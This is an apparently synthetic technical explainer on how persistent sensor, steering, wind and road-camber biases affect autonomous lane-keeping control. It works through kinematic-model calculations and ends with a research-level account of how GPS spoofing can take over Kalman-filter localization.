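# Robustness of autonomous driving control to time-correlated perturbations

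## Lane keeping and perturbations that persist over time

Lane keeping means steering a vehicle so that it stays in its lane. Many times a second, a self-driving car's software estimates where the car is, compares that with where it should be, and commands a steering angle. Sensor errors, wind, and differences between the commanded and actual wheel angles are all perturbations, and a controller is robust if it keeps the car in its lane despite them. A time-correlated perturbation is one whose value at one moment resembles its value a moment earlier, such as the error of a gyroscope that reads slightly high all afternoon.

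A hypothetical car with 2.7 m between its axles travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a straight motorway, and its software updates the steering 20 times a second. If the front wheels miss the commanded angle by an independent random amount at each step, typically 0.1° to either side, each miss turns the car by about 0.06°. Misses to the left and right partly cancel, so after *n* steps the heading error is roughly √*n* times the error from a single miss. After two seconds, or 40 steps, the heading is off by about 0.35°.

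If the error is instead a constant 0.1° to the left, all 40 steps turn the car the same way, and their effects add up to a heading error of 2.2°. If nothing corrects it, the car is by then about 1.2 m to the left of its line, which puts an ordinary car over the boundary of an ordinary lane. Under the random error, it would typically be 0.2 m off.

The gap between the effects of random and steady error widens when the software updates more often. At 100 updates a second, the random error leaves the heading only 0.16° off after two seconds, while the steady error still leaves it 2.2° off. A claim that a controller tolerates a given number of degrees of random noise therefore means little without the time step.

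A working controller would respond well before two seconds had passed, and feedback reduces both errors. But the random error has usually changed sign before a correction takes effect, leaving little to correct, while the steady error needs a steady correction for as long as it lasts.

### The control loop and where errors enter it

Cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect lane markings and surroundings, a satellite receiver provides position, and an inertial measurement unit measures turning rate with gyroscopes and acceleration with accelerometers. Localization combines these readings into one estimate of the car's position and heading. Planning chooses the path for the next few seconds, and steering control converts that path into a command for the motor that steers the wheels. The cycle then repeats as a closed loop, meaning that each steering action changes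 what the sensors measure next.

Errors can enter a control loop at almost any point. *CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026), a test framework built on a simulated 1:43-scale racing car, combines several of them. Steering commands reach the car about 20 ms late, disturbances act on its motion, and noise and a drifting gyroscope bias corrupt the measurements sent back to the controller.

For lane keeping, the important distinction is between errors in what the controller observes and errors in how its commands are carried out. If the wheels sit 0.1° left of the commanded angle, the car moves left, localization registers the movement, and the controller steers right to correct it. But if the position estimate is 0.3 m too far to the right, a perfect controller will hold the car 0.3 m left of the centre line and compute a lateral error (the car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane)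 of zero. Stronger feedback only brings the car to the wrong place sooner. The control loop can detect this error only if a second, independent measurement disagrees with the first.

Wind and sloping roads push on the car itself, but their effect shows up in the sensors, as that of command errors does. Feedback does not necessarily remove this effect. In *The importance of unsteady aerodynamics to road vehicle dynamics*, Fuller, Best and colleagues simulated a car at 30 m/s in a constant crosswind of 4.3 m/s, with a driver model whose steering effort is proportional to the expected deviation from the path. The car settled 0.08 m off its line and stayed there. Proportional steering leaves an offset in a constant wind because, with no deviation, there would be no steering effort to counter the wind.

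In many newer systems, a policy (a learned rule that turns observations into driving actions) replaces some of the hand-written planning and control. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximize a numerical reward. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving planners, tests both kinds of policy, and the reward for its reinforcement-learning planner covers progress, safety and comfort. The two methods differ in the off-course driving they expose a policy to. Recorded drivers seldom stray far from their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back.

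An adversary is an algorithm that chooses perturbations, within set limits, to make the policy fail. The literature on robust reinforcement learning also distinguishes observations from commands. A state adversary alters what the policy observes but not the true situation, and an action adversary alters the action before it reaches the vehicle.

### Five models of an error over time

Let the error at step $k$ be $e_k$. Common models differ in how $e_{k+1}$ depends on $e_k$. The three random models in the table use the same five draws from a standard normal distribution (1.0, 0.4, −0.8, 1.2, −0.6), so only this rule differs between them. The sum in the last column matters most for a steering error, because the heading error grows with it.

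| Error in degrees | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, σ = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Constant bias of 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Random walk, increments of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck, same increments | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.077 | 0.039 | 0.25 |
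| Temporally coupled, ε = 0.10, ε̄ = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

White noise is uncorrelated over time. The error at step $k$ is $e_k = \sigma \varepsilon_k$, where the $\varepsilon_k$ are independent standard normal draws and σ sets the typical size. A constant bias is the other extreme, with $e_k = b$ at every step. In *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping*, Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2018) assume that the steering has an unknown, constant offset, and the controller learns bounds on it while driving.

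A random walk adds a fresh random increment to the previous error:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k + s\,\varepsilon_k .$$

The standard deviation of a random walk after $n$ steps is $s\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of each step. This unbounded growth suits a quantity with no natural value to return to, at least over a limited time, but a long enough simulation will produce absurdly large errors.

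The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process cures this with a pull back towards a mean μ, usually zero:

$$dx_t = \theta(\mu - x_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t .$$

Here θ is the strength of the pull (the mean reversion), σ is the volatility, and $dW_t$ is a random push whose variance equals the length of the time interval. With μ = 0, a simulator with time step Δt shrinks the old error a little and adds a new random increment:

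$$e_{k+1} = (1 - \theta\,\Delta t)\,e_k + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\varepsilon_k .$$

The correlation between two values τ seconds apart is $e^{-\theta\tau}$, which falls to 37% after 1/θ seconds, the correlation time. The error's long-run standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\theta}$. The row in the table uses θ = 2 per second and steps of 0.05 s, so each step removes a tenth of the existing error before adding the new increment. The volatility σ is about 0.22° per square root of a second, and the long-run standard deviation is 0.11°, close to the 0.10° of the white noise in the table. With θ = 0 the process is a random walk, or a constant bias if σ is also 0.

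Canevaro and colleagues perturb the steering-rate command with white noise and with time-correlated noise from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process (θ = 2 per second), using the same three values of σ (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) "for direct comparison". These values are the standard deviations of the white noise in rad/s, but the standard deviation of the correlated noise settles at half of each. With steps of 0.05 s, the correlated noise still has nearly twice the accumulated effect on the steering angle over two seconds. Because the steering angle is the running total of the steering rate, white noise on the rate also makes the angle drift, as a random walk, until the planner corrects it.

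The fifth model makes no use of probability. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, a paper that also proposes a training method against such errors, objected to how earlier work limited the adversary. Those limits applied to each time step separately, so an adversary could blow a hard wind from one side and, a step later, an equally hard wind from the other. Their definition keeps the limit on size and adds a limit on change. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, whether of an observation or of an action, it must satisfy

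$$\|p_t\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar{\varepsilon} .$$

The table shows an adversary that starts from zero and pushes left as fast as these limits allow. With ε̄ at one fifth of ε, the usual setting in the paper's experiments, the adversary needs five steps to reach full strength and can then stay there indefinitely. Swinging from full left to full right takes ten steps.

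The second limit stops mattering once ε̄ is large enough. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \|p_{t+1}\| + \|p_t\| \le 2\varepsilon ,$$

so two perturbations that both respect the size limit can never differ by more than 2ε. The extreme case is a full reversal, from +0.10° to −0.10°, a change of 0.20°. A limit of 0.25° per step forbids nothing that the size limit had not already forbidden, and the adversary is back to choosing every step freely. The older kind of adversary is thus a special case of the new one.

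This definition allows perturbations to persist but doesn't require them to. A constant bias at full strength satisfies it for any ε̄, even zero, but so does no perturbation at all, and a slow weave from side to side satisfies it if ε̄ is large enough. Because ε̄ limits the change per step, the change it allows per second depends on the number of steps per second. A limit of 0.02° per step allows 0.4° per second at 20 steps per second and 2° per second at 100.

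Liang and colleagues also argue that the added limit can make an adversary stronger. The limit leaves a learning algorithm fewer sequences to try, so the algorithm finds the most damaging ones sooner if they push steadily in one direction. The worst possible sequence gets no worse, because every sequence that meets both limits was already available under the first alone.

### Physical sources, their sizes and how long they last

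Gyroscopes are the best documented case. *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026) attributes their slowly varying bias to miscalibration, temperature changes and switch-on transients, and notes that engineers usually model it as a random walk. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Setting of IMU Parameters in Kalman Filtering-based Information Fusion*, instead use a first-order Gauss-Markov process, also called the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. For one commercial unit they derive a bias of about 2° per hour, with a correlation time of 106 s on two axes and 529 s on the third. The 529 s figure is uncertain because it depends on where one reads a curve that is flat from 400 to 1,000 s, and reading it at 400 s would give about 210 s. The difference hardly matters for lane keeping, because a car can leave its lane within a few seconds, and any of these biases is nearly constant over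 that time.

A bias of 2° per hour is also harmless on that scale, but the offset over temperature, a less prominent figure in the data sheet, can cause trouble. Bosch's *Inertial measurement unit base*, a summary of a sensor for assisted and automated driving, lists a bias instability of 2.3° per hour and an offset over temperature of 0.04° per second, or 144° per hour, which is about sixty times larger. If a car at 30 m/s relied on the gyroscope alone for ten seconds, the bias instability would shift its estimated position sideways by less than 2 cm, and the offset by about a metre. Cheaper gyroscopes can be even worse. *A Comparison of Three Measurement Models* (2020) lists a bias of 200° per hour for a low-cost unit, compared with 0.5° and 0.02° per hour for better ones.

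Other sensors normally keep this in check, so it turns into localization drift mainly when they drop out. Wheel speeds are a poor substitute. *Wheel-INS* (2019) found that in a conventional combination of wheel odometry and inertial sensors, the vehicle's forward speed and the assumption that it does not slide sideways were not enough to determine the gyroscope's bias, and the estimated track drifted badly. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) describes such an episode on a racing car. While the satellite signal was missing, errors from integrating acceleration data built up in the car's estimated lateral position. When the signal came back, the estimate jumped, and the controller steered harder in response. The error grew slowly and vanished suddenly, and none of the smooth models describes the sudden change. A tight limit on how much the error can change per step would exclude it.

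Calibration errors last longer. A camera or lidar that points slightly to one side misplaces everything it detects, and the position error grows with distance. *CaLiV* (2025) notes that a lidar yaw error of 1° shifts the measured position of an object 100 m away by nearly 2 m. The same angle shifts a lane marking 20 m ahead by about 0.35 m. According to *Cal or No Cal* (2025), temperature changes and vibration cause sensors to lose their calibration on the road. The resulting error in the observations persists until the sensors are recalibrated.

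On the command side, the usual persistent perturbation is a steering bias, a lasting difference between the angle commanded and the angle the wheels take. Mishra, Dhar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Joint Calibration of Steering Offset and Planar LiDAR Extrinsics*, attribute it to misalignment, wear and inconsistent angle encoders. They estimated offsets of 0.92° and −1.11° on two warehouse robots, and the first estimate was the same with and without a 500 kg load. The robots are slow and their users often took them apart, so these figures are a poor guide to road cars. The settings of driving software are more relevant. Autoware Foundation's *Steer Offset Estimator*, part of an open-source self-driving system, by default gives a warning at an offset of 0.005 and does not apply a calibration beyond 0.05. Its formulas use radians, so these are about 0.3° and 2.9°. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK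 Reference* requires its own calibration to find the offset to within 0.8°. Autoware's warning threshold and NVIDIA's tolerance would both allow a bias several times the 0.1° that took the motorway car over the line in two seconds, so feedback has to correct the bias that remains after calibration.

Figures for steering offsets are not always directly comparable, because some refer to the road wheels and others to the steering wheel. In a heavy truck, the steering wheel angle is about 20 times the road wheel angle, according to *Real-Time Calibration of the Steering Wheel Angle Sensor* (Larsén, 2017), a thesis written with the truck maker Scania. Larsén distinguishes temporary offsets, which appear when an uneven load shifts the wheels, from offsets that last until the next service, which come from bent axle parts, tyre wear or the service itself.

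*Shift & Drift* uses Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise to represent errors from wheel misalignment and crosswind. The noise has a correlation time of half a second, so it does not represent wheel misalignment well, because misalignment persists. Canevaro and colleagues present the noise as a standard stress test and not as a copy of any particular fault, but it does not test whether a planner can handle a lasting bias.

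Wind is a better match. In the wind data that Fuller and colleagues used for their simulation, most of the energy lies below 1 Hz, in changes that take a second or more. When they replaced the steady 4.3 m/s crosswind with a varying one of the same average speed, the average deviation barely changed, at 0.067 m, but the two runs differed by as much as 0.22 m. Ali and colleagues simulate crosswind largely by adding a new random sideways velocity at every step, which is closer to buffeting than to wind on an open road.

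The effect of wind depends on how quickly it changes as well as how long it persists. Brandt, Sebben and Jacobson (2020), in *Quantitative High Speed Stability Assessment of a Sports Utility Vehicle*, cite road measurements in Germany in which gusts typically met the car at 2 to 10° from straight ahead. In 72% of the gusts, the flow crossed from one side of the car to the other. They also report that human drivers can correct for changes slower than 0.5 Hz but may amplify those between 0.5 and 2 Hz, because the wind has already changed by the time the correction arrives. An automatic controller presumably also amplifies disturbances in some frequency range, which depends on its delays and gains.

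Road camber, the sideways slope that drains rainwater, pulls a vehicle to one side for as long as the slope continues. TxDOT's *Pavement Cross Slope*, the Texas design rule, recommends 2% and normally allows no more than 3% on straight roads. Larsén gives the sideways acceleration as $g\sin\theta$, where θ is the angle of the slope. At a 2% slope, this is about 0.2 m/s². Manufacturers set vehicles up to cope with ordinary slopes, so the pull becomes noticeable mostly where the camber is steeper than the design rules call for. The American design guidance *Cross Slope* warns that vehicles can drift on such roads and become unstable when they change lanes over the crown. The slope reverses at the crown, so a correction that suited one lane pushes the vehicle the wrong way in the next.

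## Calculating when a bias takes the car out of its lane

A short calculation can estimate whether an error will take a car out of its lane, and how soon. The usual starting point is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. It describes the car's motion using geometry alone, assuming the tyres never slip sideways. *Vehicle steering* (Astrom and Murray, 2019), which contains the computations for a running example in their control textbook, simplifies this model for a car on a nearly straight path, and the same simplification works here.

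Let $e$ be the lateral error and ψ the car's heading relative to the lane, both positive to the left. The speed is $v$, the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) is $L$, the commanded angle of the front wheels is δ, and the steering bias is $b$. Geometry gives

$$\dot e = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{L}\tan(\delta + b).$$

Lane keeping involves angles of a few degrees at most, for which the sine and the tangent nearly equal the angle itself in radians:

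$$\dot e = v\,\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{L}(\delta + b).$$

From here on, the example is a car travelling at 30 m/s, with a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a margin of 0.85 m on each side. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts et al., 2019) derives this margin for a mid-size car on an American freeway. The car is 1.85 m wide and the lane is 3.6 m wide, which leaves 0.875 m on each side, and the tightest interchange curves reduce this to 0.85 m. On local roads, the same car has a margin of only 0.48 m.

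### With no correction

Suppose the controller goes on commanding straight ahead, so that δ = 0. A constant bias then turns the car at a steady rate, and the lateral error grows with the square of time:

$$\psi = \frac{v}{L}\,b\,t, \qquad e = \frac{v^2}{2L}\,b\,t^2 .$$

A bias of 0.1° is 0.00175 rad, which gives $e = 0.28\,t^2$ in metres. The car reaches the 0.85 m margin after about 1.7 s, or 52 m. At half the speed it would take twice as long but cover the same 52 m, because in this model the steering angle alone determines the shape of the path. A bias four times as large halves both the time and the distance.

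These equations describe the centre of the rear axle. Qin and Li (2022), in *A Nonlinear Lateral Controller Design for Vehicle Path-following*, complain that some of the literature applies them to other points on the car, which can lead to poor control in practice. The choice of point matters a little in the example because the car is pointing left as it drifts left. The front corner, about 3.7 m ahead of the rear axle, therefore crosses the line first, after about 1.6 s.

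### The resting error under feedback

A simple controller steers against the lateral error and the heading error in proportion to their size. It has to work from measurements, though, and these may contain a position bias $s$ and a heading bias $h$:

$$\delta = -k_1(e + s) - k_2(\psi + h).$$

The gain $k_1$ sets how much the car steers per metre of lateral error, and $k_2$ how much per radian of heading error. Bujarbaruah and colleagues build their lane-keeping controller around a linear law of the same kind, though with two more variables (the rates of change of both errors). Putting this command into the equations of motion gives

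$$\ddot e + \frac{v k_2}{L}\,\dot e + \frac{v^2 k_1}{L}\,e = \frac{v^2}{L}\,(b - k_1 s - k_2 h).$$

This equation also describes a weight on a spring with a damper, pushed by a force. The natural frequency, at which the weight would oscillate without the damper, is $\omega = v\sqrt{k_1/L}$. The damping ratio is $z = k_2/(2\sqrt{k_1 L})$, and at 0.7 the car returns to its line quickly with hardly any overshoot. The example uses $k_1$ = 0.005 rad/m and $k_2$ = 0.166, which give a natural frequency of 1.27 rad/s and a damping ratio of 0.70.

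If the biases are constant, the car eventually stops moving sideways and drives parallel to the lane. Both derivatives of $e$ are then zero, and what remains is the resting error:

$$e = \frac{b}{k_1} - s - \frac{k_2}{k_1}\,h .$$

The first term is the same kind of offset that Fuller and colleagues' simulated driver showed in a steady crosswind. To cancel a 0.1° leftward bias in the wheel angle, the controller must command 0.1° to the right, which it does only once the car is 0.35 m left of centre. The position bias shifts the car by an amount equal to the bias, whatever the gains.

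The ratio $k_2/k_1$ in the last term is a distance, 33 m in the example. The control law is equivalent to $-k_1(e + 33\,\psi)$, so it steers according to where the car will be 33 m further on if it holds its present heading. *Localization and Perception for Control of a Low Speed Autonomous Shuttle* (2024) describes a controller that does this explicitly by adding a preview distance times the sine of the heading error to the measured deviation. Any heading bias is therefore multiplied by 33 m, and a bias of 0.5° puts the car 0.29 m off centre.

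A steering bias of about 0.25° is enough to take the car out of its lane. The car crosses the line about 2.4 s after the bias appears and settles 0.87 m off centre. On a local road, where the car has 0.48 m to spare, 0.14° would be enough. An offset of about 0.3°, Autoware's default warning threshold, would put the example car 1 m off centre, and the 0.8° that NVIDIA tolerates would put it 2.8 m off centre.

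The result depends heavily on $k_1$. Astrom and Murray choose theirs for comfort, limiting sideways acceleration to about 1.5 m/s² during a lane change at 30 m/s. In unscaled units, their loop has the same damping as the example but a natural frequency of only 0.7 rad/s. A bias of 0.1°, which a slightly bent steering arm could cause, would leave their car resting 1.07 m off centre, too far to stay in its lane. The design is still reasonable for changing lanes.

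Raising $k_1$ shrinks the first term, but there is a practical limit to how far it can be raised. With the example's gains, an error of 1 m already requires 1.6 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Ten times the gain would require 16 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver, and would make the car steer abruptly in response to every small fluctuation in the position estimate. Integral action, which keeps adding steering for as long as a measured error lasts, removes the first term without such a high gain, but it cannot remove $s$.

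Mishra and colleagues tested the effect of a steering offset on their warehouse robots. They estimated the offset, then made one run with the estimate added to the steering command, to exaggerate the fault, and another with it subtracted. Adding it increased the distances from the planned path and gave their distribution a heavy tail, while subtracting it improved the tracking. Their indoor course allowed only a few tens of metres of travel, and they expect a far larger effect on routes of hundreds of metres. The formula only partly supports this. In the example, the car first reaches its resting error after 2.6 s, or 78 m, so a test over 30 m would understate the effect. Beyond 78 m the error stops growing, unless the controller has no position feedback.

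### Small biases that add up

The three terms in the resting error simply add, so what matters is whether their signs agree. Suppose the wheels sit 0.1° to the left, the position estimate is 0.3 m too far to the right, and the heading estimate is 0.5° too far to the right. Every one of these errors pushes the car left:

$$e = 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.29 = 0.94\ \text{m}.$$

Together, the three biases take the car 9 cm over the line, although none moves it more than 0.35 m alone. Testing them in pairs would not reveal the problem either, because the worst pair leaves the car 0.65 m off centre, still within its lane. If all three appeared at once, the car would cross the line in about 2.1 s.

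If the sign of any one of the three faults is reversed, the car stays within 0.36 m of the centre. Three independent faults have the same sign one time in four, so an engineer who looks at a single car will probably see the harmless case. Independent errors are commonly combined as the root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.54 m here, comfortably inside the lane. That is a reasonable typical value for a fleet, but it leaves out the quarter of cars in which all three errors have the same sign. That share can be higher when faults have a common cause. For instance, a camera that has twisted on its mount may corrupt both heading and position.

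A heading error can satisfy a localization requirement and still make the controller steer the car out of its lane. Reid and colleagues allow a mid-size car on a freeway a maximum position error of 0.72 m and a maximum heading error of 1.5°. They count the heading error as only about 0.13 m of the margin, because it swings the corners of the car by that much. This is correct for checking whether the car is in its lane at a given moment, but a controller with a 33 m preview turns a lasting 1.5° error into a 0.87 m offset, which would by itself take the car over the line.

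Even their everyday accuracy figures, which errors should stay within 95% of the time, leave less margin in the lane than they appear to. A lasting position error of 0.24 m, a lasting heading error of 0.51° and a steering bias of 0.1° add up to a lateral offset of 0.88 m.

Good systems usually do much better than this. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes*, tested localization on motorway trucks in Texas. On ordinary stretches, their own system's typical error was 0.022 m sideways and 0.038° in heading. With the example's controller, these errors would move the car about 4 cm. Apollo, an open-source system they tested for comparison, had a typical heading error of 0.12°, but the error reached 1.55° at one point. If that had lasted, it would have moved the example car 0.9 m. How far the car moves depends on how long such a peak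 lasts, which Cheng and colleagues don't report. A heading error of 1.5° that vanishes after a tenth of a second moves the car only about 5 cm.

*Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) reviews a controller for autonomous buses that treats heading bias, steering bias and road-curvature error as three separate unknowns. This is sensible because any of them could produce the same measured sideways offset.

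### Why correlation matters at equal size

The spring-and-damper equation also explains why a large random error can be harmless. The control loop acts as a low-pass filter, like a weight on a soft spring that follows a slow push and hardly responds to a fast one. If the steering error swings back and forth once every ten seconds, the car's lateral error reaches 97% of what a constant bias of the same size would cause, but at one swing per second it reaches 4%. The same filter acts on all three biases because they all enter through the right-hand side of the equation.

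Real errors are rarely so regular, and the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is a better model of them. Multiplying its power at each frequency by the square of the loop's response, and adding up over all frequencies, gives the spread (standard deviation) of the lateral error. Relative to the resting error from a constant bias of equal size, the spread is

$$\sqrt{\frac{x\,(1 + 2zx)}{2z\,(1 + 2zx + x^2)}}\,,$$

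where $x$ is the natural frequency times the correlation time and $z$ is the damping ratio. For small $x$ the expression shrinks towards zero, and for large $x$ it approaches one. What counts as slow therefore depends on the car's own reaction time. Here the natural frequency of 1.27 rad/s puts the boundary at a correlation time of roughly 0.8 s.

The table applies this to steering errors with a standard deviation of 0.1°. The last column uses Rice's formula, which gives the average rate at which a random signal crosses a given level.

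| Steering error, standard deviation 0.1° | Spread relative to a constant bias | Spread of lateral error | Average time to a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, renewed every 0.05 s | 15% | 0.05 m | practically never |
| Correlation time 0.1 s | 30% | 0.10 m | practically never |
| Correlation time 0.5 s | 61% | 0.21 m | 2.7 hours |
| Correlation time 1 s | 76% | 0.26 m | 12 minutes |
| Correlation time 5 s | 94% | 0.33 m | 3.6 minutes |

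Increasing the correlation time from zero (white noise) to five seconds multiplies the spread by about six. The time to a lane departure falls from longer than the age of the universe to a few minutes, because the chance of a rare excursion rises steeply with the spread. A specification that gave only the standard deviation of the noise would not distinguish between the five rows.

A constant bias of 0.1° would never cause a departure in this model, since the car would settle at 0.35 m. The slow random error is more dangerous because it occasionally exceeds 0.25° and stays there long enough for the car to leave its lane. White noise exceeds 0.25° much more often, but it usually changes again within a twentieth of a second.

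The white-noise ratio still depends on $T$, the time between new noise draws. It is close to $\sqrt{\omega T/(4z)}$, so increasing the rate from 20 to 100 draws a second lowers the ratio from 15% to 7%. The 61% figure for a correlation time of 0.5 s does not apply to the planner tests of Canevaro and colleagues, because the noise in those tests acts on the steering rate.

Because this loop is well damped, a deliberately chosen steering error within 0.1° can push the car only slightly further off course than a constant error of 0.1°. The most damaging sequence switches between 0.1° left and 0.1° right about every 3.5 s, in time with the loop's own slight oscillation, and produces an offset of 0.38 m. The constant error produces over 90% of that.

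### What the model leaves out

Tyre slip is the most serious omission. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) considers the kinematic model accurate only at low speeds, because it ignores slip and becomes less accurate as speed rises. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) sets a limit on sideways acceleration instead. It compares the steering angles that the kinematic model and a detailed simulation needed for the same curves, and concludes that the kinematic model is valid while sideways acceleration stays below half of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is gravity. On a dry road that is nearly 5 m/s². A bias of 0.1° at 30 m/s produces 0.56 m/s², so by this test the model is valid for the example except on a surface like ice.

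Polack and colleagues' test is probably too lenient for this purpose. In most cars, the front tyres slip more than the rear ones in a bend, which is called understeer, so the car turns less than it would without slip. The effect grows with the square of the speed. At a given speed, it reduces turning by the same proportion in gentle and sharper bends, as long as tyre force stays proportional to slip, so keeping the steering angle small does not remove it.

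The size of the kinematic model's error depends on the car. Bujarbaruah and colleagues simulate an 1,830 kg car with a wheelbase of 2.85 m and fairly soft tyres. If their stiffness figures are per tyre, that car at 30 m/s turns as though its wheelbase were 9.7 m. The car in *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (Lee, 2025) is lighter and has stiffer tyres. Its wheelbase is 2.64 m, and it turns as though its wheelbase were 2.9 m. The kinematic model is off by a factor of more than three for the first car and by 9% for the second.

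With no correction, the kinematic model is therefore conservative. It predicts that a bias of 0.1° makes the car drift 0.85 m in 1.8 s, whereas the soft-tyred car would take about 3.4 s.

Under feedback, soft tyres do not change the resting error from a constant bias, because a car driving straight ahead has almost no slip. They do change how the car reaches that error. With the example's gains, the soft-tyred car has a damping ratio of about 0.34 instead of 0.70, and its overshoot is about a third instead of 5%. A sudden bias of 0.2° gives a resting error of 0.70 m in both models, but the soft-tyred car first swings out to about 0.92 m and leaves its lane. The kinematic model is too optimistic here. An engineer would tune the gains for the actual car, but could not tell from the kinematic model that this is necessary.

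The next model up adds tyre forces proportional to slip. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one work that considers this model valid up to 0.4 $g$ of sideways acceleration and another that sets the limit at 0.2 $g$. A 0.1° bias produces 0.06 $g$, far below both limits, so for biases of this size the extra accuracy requires only a little more algebra.

Delay makes the car's motion toward its resting error less stable without changing the error itself, so a calculation that ignores delay is optimistic. The 20 ms steering delay that Ali and colleagues simulate would hardly matter in this example, where the loop stays stable up to a delay of nearly 0.6 s. Real vehicles can tolerate far less delay. In road tests at 120 km/h, Cheng and colleagues found that their truck's control loop had little stability margin left once the measured turning rate arrived more than 100 ms late, and small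 disturbances could make it oscillate.

Part of such a delay comes from the smoothing filter commonly applied to a noisy turning-rate signal. The filter that Cheng and colleagues tried for comparison lagged about 100 ms behind the estimator they built instead. Smoothing suppresses white noise, which would have had little effect on the car anyway, but it does not remove a bias.

Saturation means that the steering cannot exceed some limit, and ignoring it also makes the calculation optimistic. At highway speed the limit is rarely mechanical. Astrom and Murray cap the wheel angle at 0.05 rad, about 3°, at 30 m/s, which in their model already produces a lateral acceleration of 1.5 g, while cancelling a 0.25° bias takes only 0.25° of steering. Saturation becomes a problem if software restricts the lane-keeping function to a much smaller angle. If the bias exceeds what the controller may command,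 the error never settles and the car keeps turning.

Curvature acts like a steering bias. On a bend of radius $R$, the wheels must turn by about $L/R$ to follow the road, and a controller that ignores this leaves the car with a lateral error. For a gentle bend of 600 m radius, the angle is 0.27°, and the example car would settle 0.93 m towards the outside, over the line. Lee reports that with an earlier controller of his, which omitted curvature from its predictions, the car occasionally left its lane when entering tight turns at high speed.

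Most controllers estimate the curvature and add the necessary steering in advance, so only the error in the estimate remains. If the estimate for the 600 m bend is 10% too low, the car rests 0.09 m towards the outside. A steering bias adds to this offset if it pushes the car in the same direction and subtracts from it otherwise. A car with 0.8 m of resting error on the straight will therefore stay in its lane through bends in one direction and leave it on bends in the other.

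## Perturbations planned by an attacker over many time steps

In the previous section's model, a carefully timed steering error does little more harm than a constant one. Real systems have components that the model omits, and these let an attacker do more harm by planning ahead. Localization software discards measurements that look wrong, so a false position must stay close to the expected one. The allowed difference varies from second to second, and an attacker can wait until it is large. Limits on how fast the steering can turn make a single false camera image harmless, but a long series of false images can still do harm.

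### How a false satellite position takes over localization

In GPS spoofing, an attacker sends a counterfeit signal stronger than the real one, which can make a receiver compute a position the attacker chooses. This is possible because civilian GPS signals carry no authentication. Self-driving cars normally combine GPS with lidar and inertial measurements, and many engineers expected this fusion to defeat spoofing. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Apollo's localization software.

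The software uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the car's position and its uncertainty. Between measurements, the filter updates the estimate using inertial data. When a measurement arrives, the filter shifts the estimate part of the way towards it. It shifts the estimate further when the estimate is more uncertain or the measurement is more precise. An outlier test discards any measurement more than about two standard deviations from the filter's prediction.

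Apollo receives one GPS position and five lidar positions a second. Let $x$ be the sideways error in the estimate and δ the sideways offset of the false GPS position from the car's true position. In a simplified, one-dimensional version, each lidar reading shrinks the error to $(1-K_L)\,x$, and each GPS reading changes it to $(1-K_G)\,x + K_G\,\delta$. The gains $K_L$ and $K_G$ are the fractions by which the estimate moves towards each kind of reading. Under a constant offset, the error just after each GPS reading settles at

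$$x = \frac{K_G\,\delta}{1-(1-K_G)(1-K_L)^5}.$$

Suppose $K_L$ is 0.5 and $K_G$ is 0.1. An offset of 0.5 m then shifts the estimate by only 0.05 m, because the lidar removes almost all of the error between GPS readings. If the lidar matching becomes unreliable, so that $K_L$ falls to 0.05 and $K_G$ rises to 0.3, the same offset shifts the estimate by 0.33 m. If the estimate moves so far that the lidar readings fail the outlier test, the filter rejects them even though they are correct. $K_L$ is then zero, and the estimate moves all the way to the false position. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

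To see how often this could happen, Shen and colleagues took a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, and searched for the most damaging series of ten false positions, one per second. The first false position could move the estimate by at most 0.06 m. In 76% of the ten-second windows, the series could not produce an error of 0.895 m, which they count as enough to leave a local road. In 14%, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 m. The search maximized the error at each step, so a series that produced less error early on might produce more by the end. With artificial, noise-free data, the error never exceeded 0.076 m. Fusion therefore protects the car most of the time, and ordinary sensor noise and imperfect lidar matching make the large errors possible.

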